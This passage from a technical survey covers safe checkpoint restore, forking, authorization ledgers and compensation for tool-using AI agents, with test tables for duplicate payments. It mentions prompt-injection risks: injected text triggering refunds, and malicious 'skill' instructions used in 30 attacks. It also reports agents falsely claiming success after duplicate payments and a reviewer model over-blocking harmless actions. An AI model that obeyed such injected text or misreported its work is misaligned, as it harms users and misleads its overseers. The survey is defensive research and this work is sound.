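Some of these orders may still be unsafe, because starting one of them could leave another required result with no permitted way to finish. The checker removes them by repeatedly applying the rule

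Φ(B) = {(o, y) ∈ B₀ : for every beginning z of y, and every result o′ that the workflow still allows after z, there is some (o′, y′) ∈ B where y′ begins with z}.

The checker starts with B₀ and repeatedly removes unsafe orders until nothing changes, because removing one order can make another unsafe. Any orders that remain form the largest safe set, so the runtime blocks nothing that it could safely have allowed. If none remain, the checker returns the list of removals with a reason for each, which another program can verify as a proof that no safe set of rules exists.

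Two plans can each be safe but impossible to keep open together, as in this software release example. The normal plan is to get approval (y) and then deploy (x). The emergency plan is to deploy first and then file a report (z). The policy permits yx and xz, and their prefixes, but not xy. The combined workflow uses the same deployment call for both plans and doesn't fix the order of calls.

| Round | Orders left | Removed | Reason |
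|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yx (normal), xz (emergency) | xz | After x, the normal plan could finish only as xy, which the policy forbids |
| 2 | yx (normal) | yx | The emergency plan no longer has any way to finish |
| 3 | None | | The checker rejects the workflow |

The runtime faces the same dilemma when the agent asks to deploy. Allowing the call makes a proper normal release impossible, and blocking it makes an emergency release impossible. Checking each plan separately would miss this conflict. Requiring the agent to commit to one plan before deploying, with a separate deployment call for each, would remove it. An agent that deployed under the emergency plan would then have chosen to give up the normal one, so the checker wouldn't have to keep both available.

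### Why the record must link calls to actions

Suppose a restored run contains the call "approve purchase 42", and the log contains one earlier approval. If that approval was for purchase 42, the restored call reuses it. If it was for a different purchase, the call needs a new authorization, which the policy may forbid. The tool's name and the text of the call aren't enough to determine which case applies.

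Zheng and colleagues prove this with two records that contain the same calls, the same actions and one authorization. In one record, the authorization belongs to the action that the restored call refers to, so the checker should accept the restore. In the other, it belongs to a different action, so the restored call would create a second authorization, which the policy forbids, and the checker should reject the restore. Without the links, the two records look identical, so any checker must give the same answer for both and be wrong about one.

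More generally, they prove that a checker missing any one of the record's four parts cannot be exact, meaning it cannot accept every safe operation and reject every unsafe one. A cautious system that has lost the links can still be safe by rejecting both restores, but it will block some harmless ones.

The links must be created correctly as well as kept. The runtime looks for an action already registered under the request's canonical form, and the checker's proof, like CapLease's, assumes that the runtime derives this form correctly.

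### Switching rules while calls are under way

A tool call can arrive while the checker is still working. For example, if the checker accepts a restore because no supplier has been paid, and the runtime authorizes a payment to R a moment later, the acceptance is out of date.

Just before the operation takes effect, the runtime compares the current record with the one the checker used. If anything relevant has changed, it discards the checker's answer and checks again. Even a call that only reuses an old authorization can invalidate the answer, because it moves the run past a step. Sending a queued request can also invalidate it.

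If nothing has changed, a single transaction closes the old rules, activates the new ones, and replaces the token for every remaining call, so a crash can't leave the system with a mix of the two sets of rules. If the runtime authorizes the payment to R before the switch, the restore has to wait for a new check. If the payment call arrives after the switch, its old token no longer works.

These guarantees cover only what the runtime authorizes, so the remote service still has to accept idempotency keys or let the runtime look up what happened.

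### Proofs, tests and running time

Zheng and colleagues checked the central part of their theory with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Six Lean modules cover the checker for workflows in which each result has a fixed order of calls. The proofs show that the checker accepts exactly when a safe set of rules exists, and that all six operations and the switch to new rules preserve safety through any finite series of later steps.

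The extension to calls that can occur in any order and the result about missing information have only written proofs. The paper discloses that OpenAI's Codex helped refine the definitions and the structure of the proofs, and states that its authors verified everything themselves. The written proofs still deserve more scrutiny than the parts Lean has checked.

All 19 tests written for the paper passed, along with 62 tests of supporting components. They ran on small constructed workflows, so they show that the code follows the theory in those cases, but not how the checker would perform with a real agent. The code also doesn't include the complete procedure for switching rules.

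The checker took between 0.11 and 53.47 milliseconds to accept workflows with 2 to 128 results, and at most 5.51 milliseconds to reject one. Zheng and colleagues measured these times on a 16-processor cloud machine and took the median of five runs.

The number of possible call orders is a greater danger than the number of results. When calls can occur in any order, the checker lists every possible order. In the largest such test, it took about 50 milliseconds to list the 720 possible orders of six calls. At the same rate, listing the more than 3.6 million orders of ten calls would take about four minutes. Fixing the order of calls wherever possible keeps the list short.

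### Whether an open-ended agent can supply a finite workflow

The runtime can only check a registered workflow that has a finite number of possible sequences of tool calls. It rejects any workflow with a loop that contains a tool call and can still lead to a result. For example, it rejects a workflow that tells an agent to "keep asking suppliers for quotes until one is under $400", unless the workflow also limits how many suppliers the agent may ask, say to five.

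A coding agent that chooses each command after reading the output of the last one fits this model poorly. Someone could register "up to 200 shell commands", but a shell command can do almost anything, so the registration would do little to limit what the agent can do. Splitting the commands into meaningful actions would require knowing the plan in advance.

The runtime can fill in registered templates, such as a payment call with the supplier left open, if it does so before the check. The policy authority and the runtime can also approve an extension that adds calls, results or rules during the run. An agent that must read Bob's invoice to learn the payee could start with a small workflow and request an extension after reading it. As with Progent's expansions, someone would then have to judge the new permission.

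In the model, only extensions change the policy, and they can only add permissions. This is a serious limit for a company that drops Carol as a supplier halfway through a run. The model cannot withdraw permission to pay her and still preserve its guarantee, because a result that depends on paying her might become impossible to finish. A real system would need a separate procedure for revoking permissions, and someone would then have to decide which results the task still requires.

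The checker seems most useful for a small number of consequential calls. A builder could register the approval, payment and shipment, and leave the searching and reading around them to an ordinary policy check. Purchases, refunds and software releases often already follow a fixed sequence like this, even when a language model does the work between the steps.

### Who may restore, fork or merge

Since a restore can revive old permissions, restoring should itself require a permission under least privilege. Limiting who can use the rewind feature helps against the employee in ACRFence's threat model who misuses it. It doesn't help against Bob's crashing receipt service, because the framework restores the run automatically after the crash.

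Automatic recovery should therefore have fewer permissions than a person restoring a checkpoint. After a crash, the framework can resume from the latest checkpoint and return stored results for actions already taken. If the agent then attempts an action that differs from the recorded one, the framework should stop and ask for approval, because nobody has chosen to depart from the original run. A person who deliberately returns to an earlier point usually wants a change, and so needs permission to fork as well as to restore.

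Existing products don't always separate these powers. According to Temporal's *Roles and permissions*, the Write permission lets someone start, signal, cancel, terminate and reset workflows. If approvals arrive as signals, the same person could reset a run and then supply the approval it needs. Temporal's *Manage custom roles* describes narrower sets of permissions, but a company should confirm that these can separate resetting from signalling before relying on them. Temporal can also record which authenticated user triggered each event, though this feature is in pre-release.

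The agent needs the tightest limits, because injected text can influence its requests. In the exact checker, the agent can only name a registered kind of edit, and the runtime works out what the edit would do. A merge that selects supplier L requires the school's signature to drop supplier R, and is allowed only while R's branch has no recorded progress. This prevents the agent from paying R and then discarding the branch that shows the payment.

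Restricting restores may do less harm than it seems, because restoring often doesn't fix the problem. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. Restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored run would have followed again. Faults also tended to enter early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run, so a useful restore would often have to go back past many later calls.

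A language model did the annotation, and most of the runs were attempts to answer research questions, so the proportions may differ for agents that pay bills. Still, the proportions suggest that whoever restores a run should usually have to state what will change, because otherwise the agent may well make the same mistake again.

### Sharing one budget between branches

Forking copies unused approvals. If a developer starts ten sandboxes from one E2B snapshot that holds an unused approval to pay Bob $500, the agents can pay him a total of $5,000 unless they all check the same ledger. Zheng and colleagues avoid this by having copied calls refer to the original action. When two branches both reach the payment to Bob, the first creates the authorization and the second reuses it.

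The total authority a fork needs depends on whether its branches are alternatives or run in parallel. If one branch pays supplier L and the other pays supplier R, they can both rely on permission to buy one laptop when they are alternatives, because the run will make only one of the payments. Parallel branches must both be able to finish, so completing the run would take two payments, and the checker rejects the fork. The agent can still compare the suppliers' prices in parallel if only one branch pays. Branches can also hold back their payments until someone chooses between them.

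A spending limit also needs a single ledger shared by all branches, so that there are no separate counters to merge. Suppose an agent with a $1,000 limit has spent $200 when it forks into two parallel branches. One branch spends another $300 and the other $400, so the true total is $900. If each branch kept its own counter, the counters would show $500 and $600 at the merge. Taking the larger number would let the agent overspend by up to $300. Adding the two would count the first $200 twice, giving $1,100 and blocking a run that is still within its limit.

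A shared ledger doesn't determine how the branches split the remaining money. If either branch may spend whatever remains, the faster one can leave the other with too little to finish. Reserving half of the remaining $800 for each branch prevents this but blocks a single $500 payment that the overall limit would have allowed. For a fork into alternatives, neither branch needs a reservation, because only one will spend anything. For parallel branches, the person who approves the fork is best placed to set the shares, and the ledger can return any unused part when a branch ends.

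## Holding back or compensating external effects

If the payment to Bob is still queued when the user restores the run, the software can delete it, leaving no duplicate to catch or money to recover. Developers can make restores safer by delaying lasting actions and planning how to offset the ones they can't delay.

### Sorting actions by how they can be undone

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis et al., 2026) classifies tool actions by whether a later action can undo the effect and whether the software can postpone it. For an agent that users may restore, this gives four groups.

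| Group | Example | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|
| Undoable inside the recovery boundary | Editing a project file | A checkpoint or a separate copy of the files |
| Delayable | Sending a confirmation email | Hold the request until the task has passed its checks |
| Compensable | Booking a hotel room with free cancellation | Book at once, record the booking, and control who may cancel it |
| Irreversible and needed at once | Emailing a supplier for a quote that the agent needs to continue | Approval beforehand, a budget in the ledger, and an idempotency key if the service accepts one |

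Nobody can unsend an email, but the confirmation email can be delayed because nothing else in the task depends on it. The request for a quote is harder to control because the agent can't choose a supplier until the reply arrives.

Payments can belong to more than one group. Atomix holds bank transfers until the end of a task, but it can let a payment run immediately if the payment service recognises idempotency keys. A key doesn't reverse a payment the user no longer wants, so holding the payment is safer if users may restore the agent to an earlier state.

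A developer has to assign each tool to a class, and the software enforces whatever class they chose. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately misclassified tools, 17 irreversible actions in 200 trials went out when they shouldn't have. An unclassified tool should therefore count as irreversible.

### Propose, hold, check, release

Atomix sits between an agent and its tools and groups related tool calls into a transaction, a set of actions that should take effect together or not at all. In the paper's example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a rental car, then emails a confirmation.

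1. **Propose.** The agent requests the three bookings and the email. Atomix makes the bookings at once because it can cancel them later.
2. **Hold.** Atomix keeps the email back and tells the agent that it's queued. When every call has returned, the software running the agent "seals" the transaction, after which nobody can add to it.
3. **Check.** Atomix waits until earlier work on the same bookings has finished, then checks that nothing the agent read has changed since. Developers can add their own test here.
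4. **Release or cancel.** If the checks pass, Atomix sends the email. If they fail, it discards the email and cancels the bookings, starting with the latest.

The waiting rule matters when several agents share a booking. Atomix numbers transactions in order. For each resource r, such as a hotel reservation, it keeps a number called frontier(r), which rises to e only when every transaction numbered below e that touches r has finished. A transaction T with number e(T) may take effect only if

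frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r that T read or changed.

If transactions 7 and 8 involve the same reservation, 8 waits for 7. If 7 then changes the reservation, 8 restarts with the new details.

A system can hold an action back and still release it when the agent isn't permitted to take it. In one test, Atomix let through all 22 requests that broke the application's rules. It blocked all 22 after the developers added those rules to its check step. The check step should include a policy check that uses the permissions in force at release, since someone may have revoked an approval while the request was waiting.

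The queue also has to stay outside the recovery boundary. Suppose the software sends Bob's payment after a checkpoint that includes the payment in the queue. If a restore brought back the old queue, the payment would look unsent and the software would send it again. A restore should leave the record of sent requests unchanged, cancel unsent requests the agent made after the checkpoint, and keep unsent ones from before it. The software should claim the approval's slot in the ledger when it releases a payment, so that a cancelled request doesn't use up the approval.

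### How well Atomix prevents unwanted effects

Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix with GPT-4.1 on 30 tasks from τ-bench, in which agents handle customer requests for a simulated shop. They gave each tool call a 30% chance of a fault and counted a task as successful only if it left no duplicates or other leftover effects. Atomix succeeded on 57% of the tasks and a method that restores checkpoints and replays the workflow succeeded on 53%, a statistical tie. The other six methods each succeeded on at most 7%.

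The results were no longer tied when the researchers tested emails. They cancelled workflows for five reasons, such as a timeout or a failed tool, and counted the emails that went out anyway.

| Method | Unwanted emails sent in 500 trials |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Checkpoint and replay | 200 |
| Compensation only | 400 |
| No transaction | 500 |
| Atomix with the email tool in the wrong class | 300 |

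Atomix sent no unwanted emails and, like every other method, delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out. Two older methods also sent no unwanted emails, but they took about 30 and 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. The researchers wrote all the competing versions themselves, so the results compare mechanisms, not finished products. Atomix is a prototype that runs in a single process.

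Atomix also can't guarantee that two irreversible actions will either both take effect or both not happen. If a transaction contains an email and a bank transfer, the email may go out and the transfer then fail. Atomix retries the transfer a few times, then stops and records which action took effect. Preventing a partial result would require support from the services themselves.

### Checking the whole task before anything leaves

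Some harmful actions look harmless until someone traces where their contents came from. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent investigating a system failure that reads logs containing a secret access key, summarizes them, and prepares a Slack message for the engineers. Reading logs and posting to Slack are normal parts of the job, so a check on each call would allow them, but the summary may reveal the key.

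Cordon holds back more than Atomix does. File changes go into a private copy of the workspace, which the agent can read as if they were real, and outgoing messages go into a queue. Cordon also records which earlier results contributed to each change or message. At the end, it checks everything together. In the paper's notation, a transaction T may take effect, or "commit", only under three conditions:

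commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, Cₜ) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D).

E is the set of external effects, which must still be in the queue. W and D are the files written and deleted, which Cordon must still be able to restore. Cₜ is the user's intent, the agent's authority and the policy at time t, when the check happens. An approval covers one action on one object, for one destination and a limited time.

Chen and colleagues built 45 workflows with a risk of this kind. An agent without protection carried out the harmful action in all 45. Adapted versions of existing defences stopped 14 in time, noticed 5 too late and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers designed the workflows around the risks that Cordon's rules address, so the perfect score shows that Cordon enforces its rules but doesn't show that they cover most real attacks. On ordinary benchmark tasks, agents did about as well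 with Cordon as without it.

Holding everything also takes time. The average risky workflow took 25.6 seconds without Cordon. With Cordon, it took 31.4 seconds if the user approved every request and 23.6 seconds if the user rejected risky ones, because the agent then stopped sooner. Undoing local changes took about 4 milliseconds, and the agent could continue correctly in all 15 trials. Restoring tracked files with Git failed in all 15 because it left other files behind.

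If the machine crashes after Cordon has sent a message, Cordon resends it only if there is evidence that the earlier attempt failed. Otherwise, it records the outcome as uncertain for a person to resolve. A user can also restore a run after the queue has released the held effects, so holding effects reduces what an authorization ledger has to do but doesn't remove the need for one.

### Branches in the operating system

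An agent that tries several solutions at once needs a separate copy of the files for each attempt. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Fork, Explore, Commit*, built BranchFS, a file system that creates these copies with little overhead. Each copy, called a branch, starts from the same frozen folder and stores only the files it changes. The first branch to succeed commits its changes to the original folder, and BranchFS invalidates the others.

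Creating a branch took less than 350 microseconds, whether the folder held 100 files or 10,000. Committing 1 KB of changes took about 0.3 milliseconds, and 1 MB took 2.1 milliseconds. Wang and Zheng also propose a Linux system call that would stop the losing branches' processes, but they haven't implemented it.

BranchFS doesn't undo network requests. If three branches each email a customer, discarding two branches still leaves all three emails in the customer's inbox. Wang and Zheng suggest holding external actions until a branch commits, but leave this to future work. Mohammadi and colleagues tested the same situation with up to 16 branches. With compensation alone, every losing branch's email went out (3,000 in 200 trials with 16 branches), while Atomix released none.

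A developer could combine the two designs, using BranchFS for files and a queue for messages and payments. The policy check should then cover the winning branch's file changes as well as its queue, since the branch might have changed the list of approved suppliers.

### Rewinding without repeating earlier calls

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent that gets stuck choose a checkpoint to return to and write a note about what went wrong. The system then restores the workspace files and the conversation from that point, adds the note, and lets the agent try again. On 82 long engineering tasks, this raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. Without the notes, the rate was only 51.2%, so an agent that goes back benefits from some record of the attempt it abandoned.

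AgentRewind treats network requests and calls to outside services as impossible to undo. When it restores a conversation, it takes the results of steps before the checkpoint from its log instead of repeating those calls. But this doesn't cover a payment made after the checkpoint, and the agent's own note may not mention it. The note can help the agent plan, but the permission system shouldn't rely on it as a record of payments, because a model wrote it.

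*Beyond Static Endpoints* (2026) describes a log that does cover later calls, for agents that write a short program of tool calls and repair it when it fails. When the repaired program runs, the software compares each write with those the earlier run completed and, if one matches, returns its stored result. It sends reads to the service again. If the program changes the order or arguments of a completed write, which could be as small a change as rewording a note to Bob, the software stops using stored results and has the agent make its calls one at a time.

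*L3M* (2026), a system for running agents, also restores only local files, but it limits in advance what an agent can send out. A fork in L3M never gets wider permissions than the agent it came from. This limits the damage from a forgotten call even if the software doesn't recognise the call.

### When a partial restore is valid

Restoring only the part of a task that failed saves work, but later parts may already have used its output. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduling assistant that proposes meeting times in one step and sends invitations in the next. If the proposed times came from an out-of-date calendar, the software can restore and repeat the first step, but the invitations have already gone out, and the new list of times may not include the one in the invitations.

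DART looks for a point from which the failed step can safely resume. The point must meet four conditions:

- the software can identify exactly which step failed;
- the work up to that point is complete enough to hand over;
- resuming there repeats only the failed step;
- the developer's rules on external effects allow a rollback across that point.

Before restoring, DART also checks whether any finished later step used the failed step's output. The invitation step did, so DART rejects the partial restore and reruns the whole task.

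A complete rerun, which Yang and colleagues call "always safe but wasteful", is safe only if repeating the task's external actions does no harm. Here, a rerun would send a second set of invitations, perhaps for a different time, while the first set was still in everyone's calendars. The assistant would need to cancel the first set, or a person would have to step in.

In an audit of 47 failures, DART allowed 35 partial restores, none of them unsafe, and correctly blocked the other 12. With only 35 cases, the true rate of unsafe restores could be as high as 10%. People also wrote and reviewed the conditions for each step beforehand, which is feasible for a booking system but much harder for an agent that chooses its steps as it runs.

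### Compensation and the permission it needs

When the software can't hold an action back, it may be able to offset it afterwards. Garcia-Molina and Salem set out the classic method in *Sagas* (1987). A saga is a long task divided into steps T₁ to Tₙ, with a compensating action Cᵢ for each step that might need one. Either every step finishes, or the system stops after some step j and offsets the finished steps in reverse order:

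T₁ T₂ … Tⱼ Cⱼ … C₂ C₁.

If an agent has booked a hotel and a car when the flight booking fails, the system cancels the car and then the hotel. This doesn't return the world to its earlier state. The hotel may charge a fee, and someone else may have wanted the room in the meantime.

Compensation conflicts with least privilege because the agent needs permissions that it wouldn't use if everything went well. These can be more dangerous than the original permission. Suppose a shop's agent is allowed to charge customers. To correct a mistaken charge, it also needs permission to make refunds, which lets it send the shop's money out. Text hidden in a customer's email might then cause it to refund a valid order.

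A restore can also cause the agent to repeat the compensation. Suppose the agent charges a customer $500 by mistake and refunds it, and the user then restores a checkpoint taken after the charge but before the refund. The restored state includes the charge but not the refund, so the agent may refund the customer again. Some services reject a second refund of the same charge. But if the shop refunds by ordinary bank transfer, the customer could receive $1,000 for a $500 charge.

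A developer can limit the permission by **granting it only for a recorded effect**. When the payment service confirms a charge, trusted code adds a matching refund approval to the ledger, for example:

```
allow refund when { charge = "ch-71" and amount <= 500 }
budget: 1
valid only after: the runtime records that the order has failed
```

The agent can't refund any other charge, and a restore can't bring the approval back once the agent has used it. The last line prevents injected text from triggering a refund simply by asking for one. If it's unclear whether the charge went through, the software has to check before it refunds anything. The refund also shouldn't restore the original approval to charge the customer, or a confused agent could charge and refund them repeatedly.

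Another choice is to **give the permission to a separate component**. In Atomix, the transaction manager runs the cancellations when a transaction fails, so the agent doesn't need a refund tool. Mohammadi and colleagues don't specify which permissions the transaction manager should have. If it can refund any charge, a mistake in the record of what to cancel could be expensive, so it makes sense to limit the manager to recorded effects as well.

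The component must also report its failures. In one test, the researchers made 30% of compensations fail. Atomix wrongly reported 36 of 600 transactions as cleanly cancelled when failure reporting was off, and made no such errors when it was on.

The developer can also **leave compensation to a person** when it requires judgement, such as deciding whether to pay a cancellation fee or ask Bob to return a duplicate payment. This is slower, and a free cancellation period may end before anyone reads the request. For routine refunds, the best default seems to be a separate component with a one-time permission for each recorded charge. A person would handle fees, disputes and unknown outcomes.

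### When a correct refusal leaves work half finished

*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that correctly refusing an action midway through a task can leave people with half-finished work, and proposes showing the user the trade-off. For example, an agent might buy a nonrefundable $400 flight and then try to book a hotel. If a policy check blocks the booking because the hotel isn't on the company's list, the user has a flight but nowhere to stay.

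A restore makes such refusals more likely, because the agent may return to a plan that it no longer has permission to finish.

Blocking single actions can stop an agent from finishing its work. In one set-up tested by Zhuang and colleagues, a small language model reviewed every action and blocked those it judged unsafe. GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 62.2% to 34.1%, although GPT-5.4 mini's didn't fall. The reviewer may have blocked many harmless actions, and it also blocked an action whenever its own answer was unreadable, so the result doesn't show how often a correct refusal stops an agent from finishing.

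After a permission refusal, the user should at least be told what has already happened and what stopping would cost. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) sets a similar rule for replies that a model provider's safety check has stopped. The software runs none of the reply's remaining calls and tells the model which calls did run. For the trip, the message to the user might be: "You have a $400 flight that can't be refunded. The hotel isn't on your company's list. You can choose a listed hotel, ask your manager for an exception, or stop here."

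Strict refusal is still better when the user has no authority to waive the rule. An employee, for example, can't approve a supplier that the company has banned. Users should be able to override only the rules that they could have set differently at the start. An attacker could also exploit the offer of a choice, for instance by getting the agent to pay a non-refundable deposit so that the user feels pressured to approve the rest. Trusted code should therefore write the message offering the choice from the ledger, without the agent's own account of why it should continue.

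The software can avoid many of these dilemmas by checking the important steps before the agent takes any of them. The exact checker does this for registered workflows, and Cordon does it by holding effects until the end. If neither is practical, the agent can take the steps in a better order, for example by booking a hotel with free cancellation before it buys the flight.

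## Testing and auditing the enforcement

If nothing goes wrong, an agent with a sound authorization ledger and one with no ledger both pay Bob $500 once. To tell them apart, a tester has to interrupt the run, restore it, let the agent continue and count the payments. The tests need simulated services, because a failed test on a live system would send real money.

### A test procedure

The tester replaces the payment service with a simulated one that keeps its own ledger of payments. This service ledger has to run in a separate process that no restore can roll back. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested how agent frameworks continue interrupted runs. In its crash tests, the simulated effect was a single database insert, so a crash couldn't separate the effect from its record and make the count wrong.

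1. Before the run, write down each approval's action and budget, and what the task should achieve.
2. Run the task once without interruption to confirm that the agent can finish it.
3. Reset everything, run the task again and kill the process at a chosen point.
4. Restore one of the available checkpoints and let the agent continue until it finishes, stops or asks for help.
5. Compare the payments in the service's ledger with the budgets.
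6. Repeat for every combination of stopping point and checkpoint.

For each approval with budget b, the service's ledger may show at most b matching payments. It may show no payment without an approval.

The tester should kill the process in each of the gaps between the approval, the claim on the ledger slot, the request, the payment, the receipt and the next checkpoint. Raising an error inside the program instead can give a different result. Khan found that when one of two parallel steps in LangGraph raised an error, a retry in the same process kept the other step's finished work, but after the process died, LangGraph ran that finished step again.

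It's better to have the program signal that it has reached the stopping point than to guess with a timer. Agno's *crash recovery* gives an example for its own agent framework. A parent process watches the database until the first checkpoint appears, kills the worker and then continues the run.

Some frameworks make it easy to find the checkpoints. Microsoft's Agent Framework has a function that lists a workflow's saved checkpoints. Its in-memory storage, though meant for tests, doesn't work for this one because the contents are lost when the process is killed. Strands Agents, another agent toolkit, saves checkpoints after the model requests a tool and after the tools finish, so the tester has to add the stopping points between those two.

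The first tests should use a script in place of the model. After the restore, the script can request the same payment with a new reference, write the amount as "500.00", or try to pay Carol. Scripted tests need no model calls and repeat exactly. The tester can then run the same cases several times with a real model, which may make calls that nobody thought to script.

### The test table for Bob's payment

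The tests in the table are based on one approval for one $500 payment to Bob on invoice INV-88. Checkpoint A comes just before the user's approval and checkpoint B just after it. The service honours idempotency keys except in test 7.

| Test | Restored checkpoint | Paid before the restore | Correct final result | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No interruption | None | – | $500 | $0 |
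| 2. Kill before the executor claims the slot | B | $0 | $500 | $0 |
| 3. Kill after the claim, before the request leaves | B | $0 | $500 | $0 |
| 4. Kill after the payment, before the receipt arrives | B | $500 | $500 | $1,000 |
| 5. Kill after the receipt, before the next checkpoint | B | $500 | $500 | $1,000 |
| 6. Restore after the run has finished | A | $500 | $500, and the user sees the earlier payment | $1,000 |
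| 7. As test 4, but the service ignores keys | B | $500 | $500, with the attempt left for a person | $1,000 |
| 8. As test 4, but the agent then tries to pay Carol | B | $500 | $500 to Bob, nothing to Carol | Any payment to Carol |
| 9. Two branches try to pay at once | B, twice | $0 | $500 in total | $1,000 |
| 10. The user revokes the approval during the restore | B | $0 | $0 | $500 |
| 11. The company drops Bob as a supplier after the checkpoint | B | $0 | $0 | $500 |
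| 12. An old backup replaces the authorization ledger | B | $500 | $500, and the policy check refuses old approvals | $1,000 |

In test 6, the agent reaches the approval question again. A simulated user who always answers yes would create a new approval, so the test should check that the software shows the earlier payment for INV-88 before the user answers.

The tester should also run test 3 with a service that ignores keys. The executor can't distinguish the crash in this run from the one in test 7, so it should leave both attempts for a person to check. Until then, Bob stays unpaid in this run, and the correct total is $0.

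### Races, revocations and old ledgers

Test 9 can pass by accident if the two branches don't reach the payment at the same time. Khan had several processes that shared one database answer the same pending LangGraph question. When they all answered at once, every process carried out the effect. With 16 processes, a single approval produced 16 effects in each of ten repetitions, on both databases he tried. LangGraph's saved state afterwards recorded only one branch.

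The simulated payment should take about as long as a real one, because duplicates are less likely when the step is short. Khan also spread the arrivals of four processes over as much as a second. When the step finished instantly, 28% of the processes carried out the effect, slightly more than the correct 25%. When the step took two seconds, all of them did.

The tester should also log when each process arrives, because a test can appear to pass only because one process arrived too late. In Khan's first attempt with two machines, the remote process connected so slowly that it arrived after the step had ended, and there were no duplicates. Khan then lengthened the step to five seconds and got a duplicate in all ten repetitions.

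For test 10, the tester pauses the restore, revokes the approval, and lets the restore finish. In a second version, the tester revokes the approval just after the executor claims the slot. The correct total in that version is $500, because the payment has already started.

Test 11 should include every place where the company keeps its rules, including any supplier list in the agent's workspace.

Test 12 deliberately breaks the assumption that nobody rolls back the ledger, to find out whether a safeguard such as the recovery number works.

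Enforcement software can change the result of a run when someone only inspects it. Khan built an optional gate for LangGraph that lets only one process claim each pending question. Reading the state of a paused run used up the claim, because LangGraph loads a run the same way whether a program is inspecting it or continuing it. He had to add a setting that marks a read as inspection only. A tester who checks the state halfway through a test could run into this kind of problem.

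### Why the agent's report is the wrong measure

A restored agent that has lost its record of paying Bob and pays him again will mistakenly report that it paid him once, because its state contains only the second payment. Agents in Li's LIMBO benchmark likewise reported success in most runs with duplicates.

The framework's own state can also fail to reveal a replay. Khan ran a two-step CrewAI task in which the first step added 1 to a counter and the second added 10. The process crashed in the second step, and after the restore CrewAI ran the first step again. The counter still ended at 11, the right answer for a single run, because CrewAI had rebuilt the state from its initial values. Only the external ledger showed that the first step had taken effect twice. If that step had charged a card, the customer would have paid twice.

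Wang and colleagues searched the logs of 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system of several cooperating agents. In 26 of them, a model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then produced a final answer that no agent had written. They found this with a plain text search, so the result doesn't depend on the language model that annotated the rest of their study.

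### Measuring useful work as well

A test that only counts payments would favor a system that refuses everything, since that system would never exceed a budget, even though it would also never pay Bob. Wang and colleagues recommend measuring safety and task completion separately, because stopping a run can preserve safety but leave the task unfinished.

Tests 1 to 3 catch such a system, because the correct total is $500 and a refusal leaves the total at zero. A larger test should also report the share of permitted tasks that the agent finished, the number of permitted calls that the software refused, and how often a person had to step in. It should also check that an approval for two payments allows both, as Xu and colleagues did in their tests of CapLease.

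Khan found that pydantic-graph, a workflow library, repeated no finished work after a crash in the middle of a step, but only because it couldn't load the file it had saved, so the run never continued.

### Searching for failures automatically

The test table covers failures the tester already knows about. The pipeline Wu and colleagues used to measure their five failure modes can help find others. It uses four AI agents, each with a separate job.

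- The **collector** runs the task and saves a trace of model outputs, tool calls, state changes and checkpoints. It also gathers the program's code and settings.
- The **analyser** turns the trace into a list of events. For each one, it records the operation, the versions of the state that went in and came out, and any source of chance. It then works out which events and states depend on each other.
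- The **checker** applies a rule for each failure mode and lists possible failures.
- The **validator** restores a checkpoint with the product's own mechanism and determines which of them really occur.

In Bob's case, the collector would record a checkpoint followed by a payment. The analyser would mark the payment as a lasting external effect, and the checker would flag it because restoring the checkpoint would return the agent to its state before the payment. The validator would restore the checkpoint and confirm that the payment still existed but the agent's record of it was gone.

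Wu and colleagues report that 98.7% of the failures the pipeline flagged were real (precision) and that it flagged 99.9% of the real failures (recall), measured against labels they assigned themselves.

The combined recall also hides the weakest result, 90% recall for unrecorded external effects, the failure behind Bob's second payment. The pipeline reported 40 such cases, so it missed about four. These cases were rare, so the misses hardly changed the combined figure.

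Wu and colleagues tested whether the reported failures mattered by picking 30 and building an attack for each, using malicious instructions that the agent loads as a "skill". All 30 attacks worked. They describe the pipeline as a way to expose failures, not to certify that an agent is secure. It would be sensible to use it to search for risky combinations of tools and checkpoints, then add them to the test table.

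### What a framework should guarantee

A tester also needs to know what the framework itself should do, apart from any policy or ledger the developer adds. Khan proposes a contract with six main requirements and two supporting ones.

| Area | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Reject state that doesn't match the application's declared format |
| Resume | Continue from the last saved state, or rebuild that same state from the log |
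| Resume | Carry out each external effect at most once on a branch |
| Resume | Make the same recovery decision whenever the saved log is the same |
| Interrupt | Use each answer from a person only once, and ignore repeat deliveries |
| Interrupt | If someone forks from a question and gives a new answer, follow the new answer |
| Supporting | Let the caller mark a request as a fork, so that it doesn't look like a retry |
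| Supporting | Let the run eventually finish |

Suppose a user has answered yes to a question, and a second, identical yes arrives. It could be an accidental repeat, which the framework must ignore, or a request to retry the step on a new branch, which the framework must carry out. If the two messages contain exactly the same information, no framework can handle both cases correctly, so forks must be marked.

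Khan checked a model of the contract with TLA+, a language for describing systems precisely enough that a program can search their possible states. The check covered about 7.4 million states in its largest version and found no violation. He then tested five products with scripted tasks.

| Product and version | Main results |
|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | Ignored a new answer at a fork, saved invalid state without an error, and repeated finished work after a crash |
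| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2 | Passed with separate steps for question and answer; another documented method repeated earlier work, as the documentation warns |
| CrewAI 1.15.2 | Repeated a finished step after a restore, although the documentation says it doesn't |
| pydantic-graph 1.107.1 | Repeated nothing, but couldn't resume after a crash in the middle of a step |
| AutoGen AgentChat 0.7.5 | Rejected damaged state with an error and repeated no effects; several requirements didn't apply or weren't part of the test |

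In LangGraph's fork failure, a person approves a payment and then goes back and refuses it, but LangGraph saves the refusal and acts on the earlier approval. Khan repeated the test 40 times with each of two Claude models, and LangGraph failed every time. A better model can't fix this, because LangGraph selects which answer to use before the model sees it.

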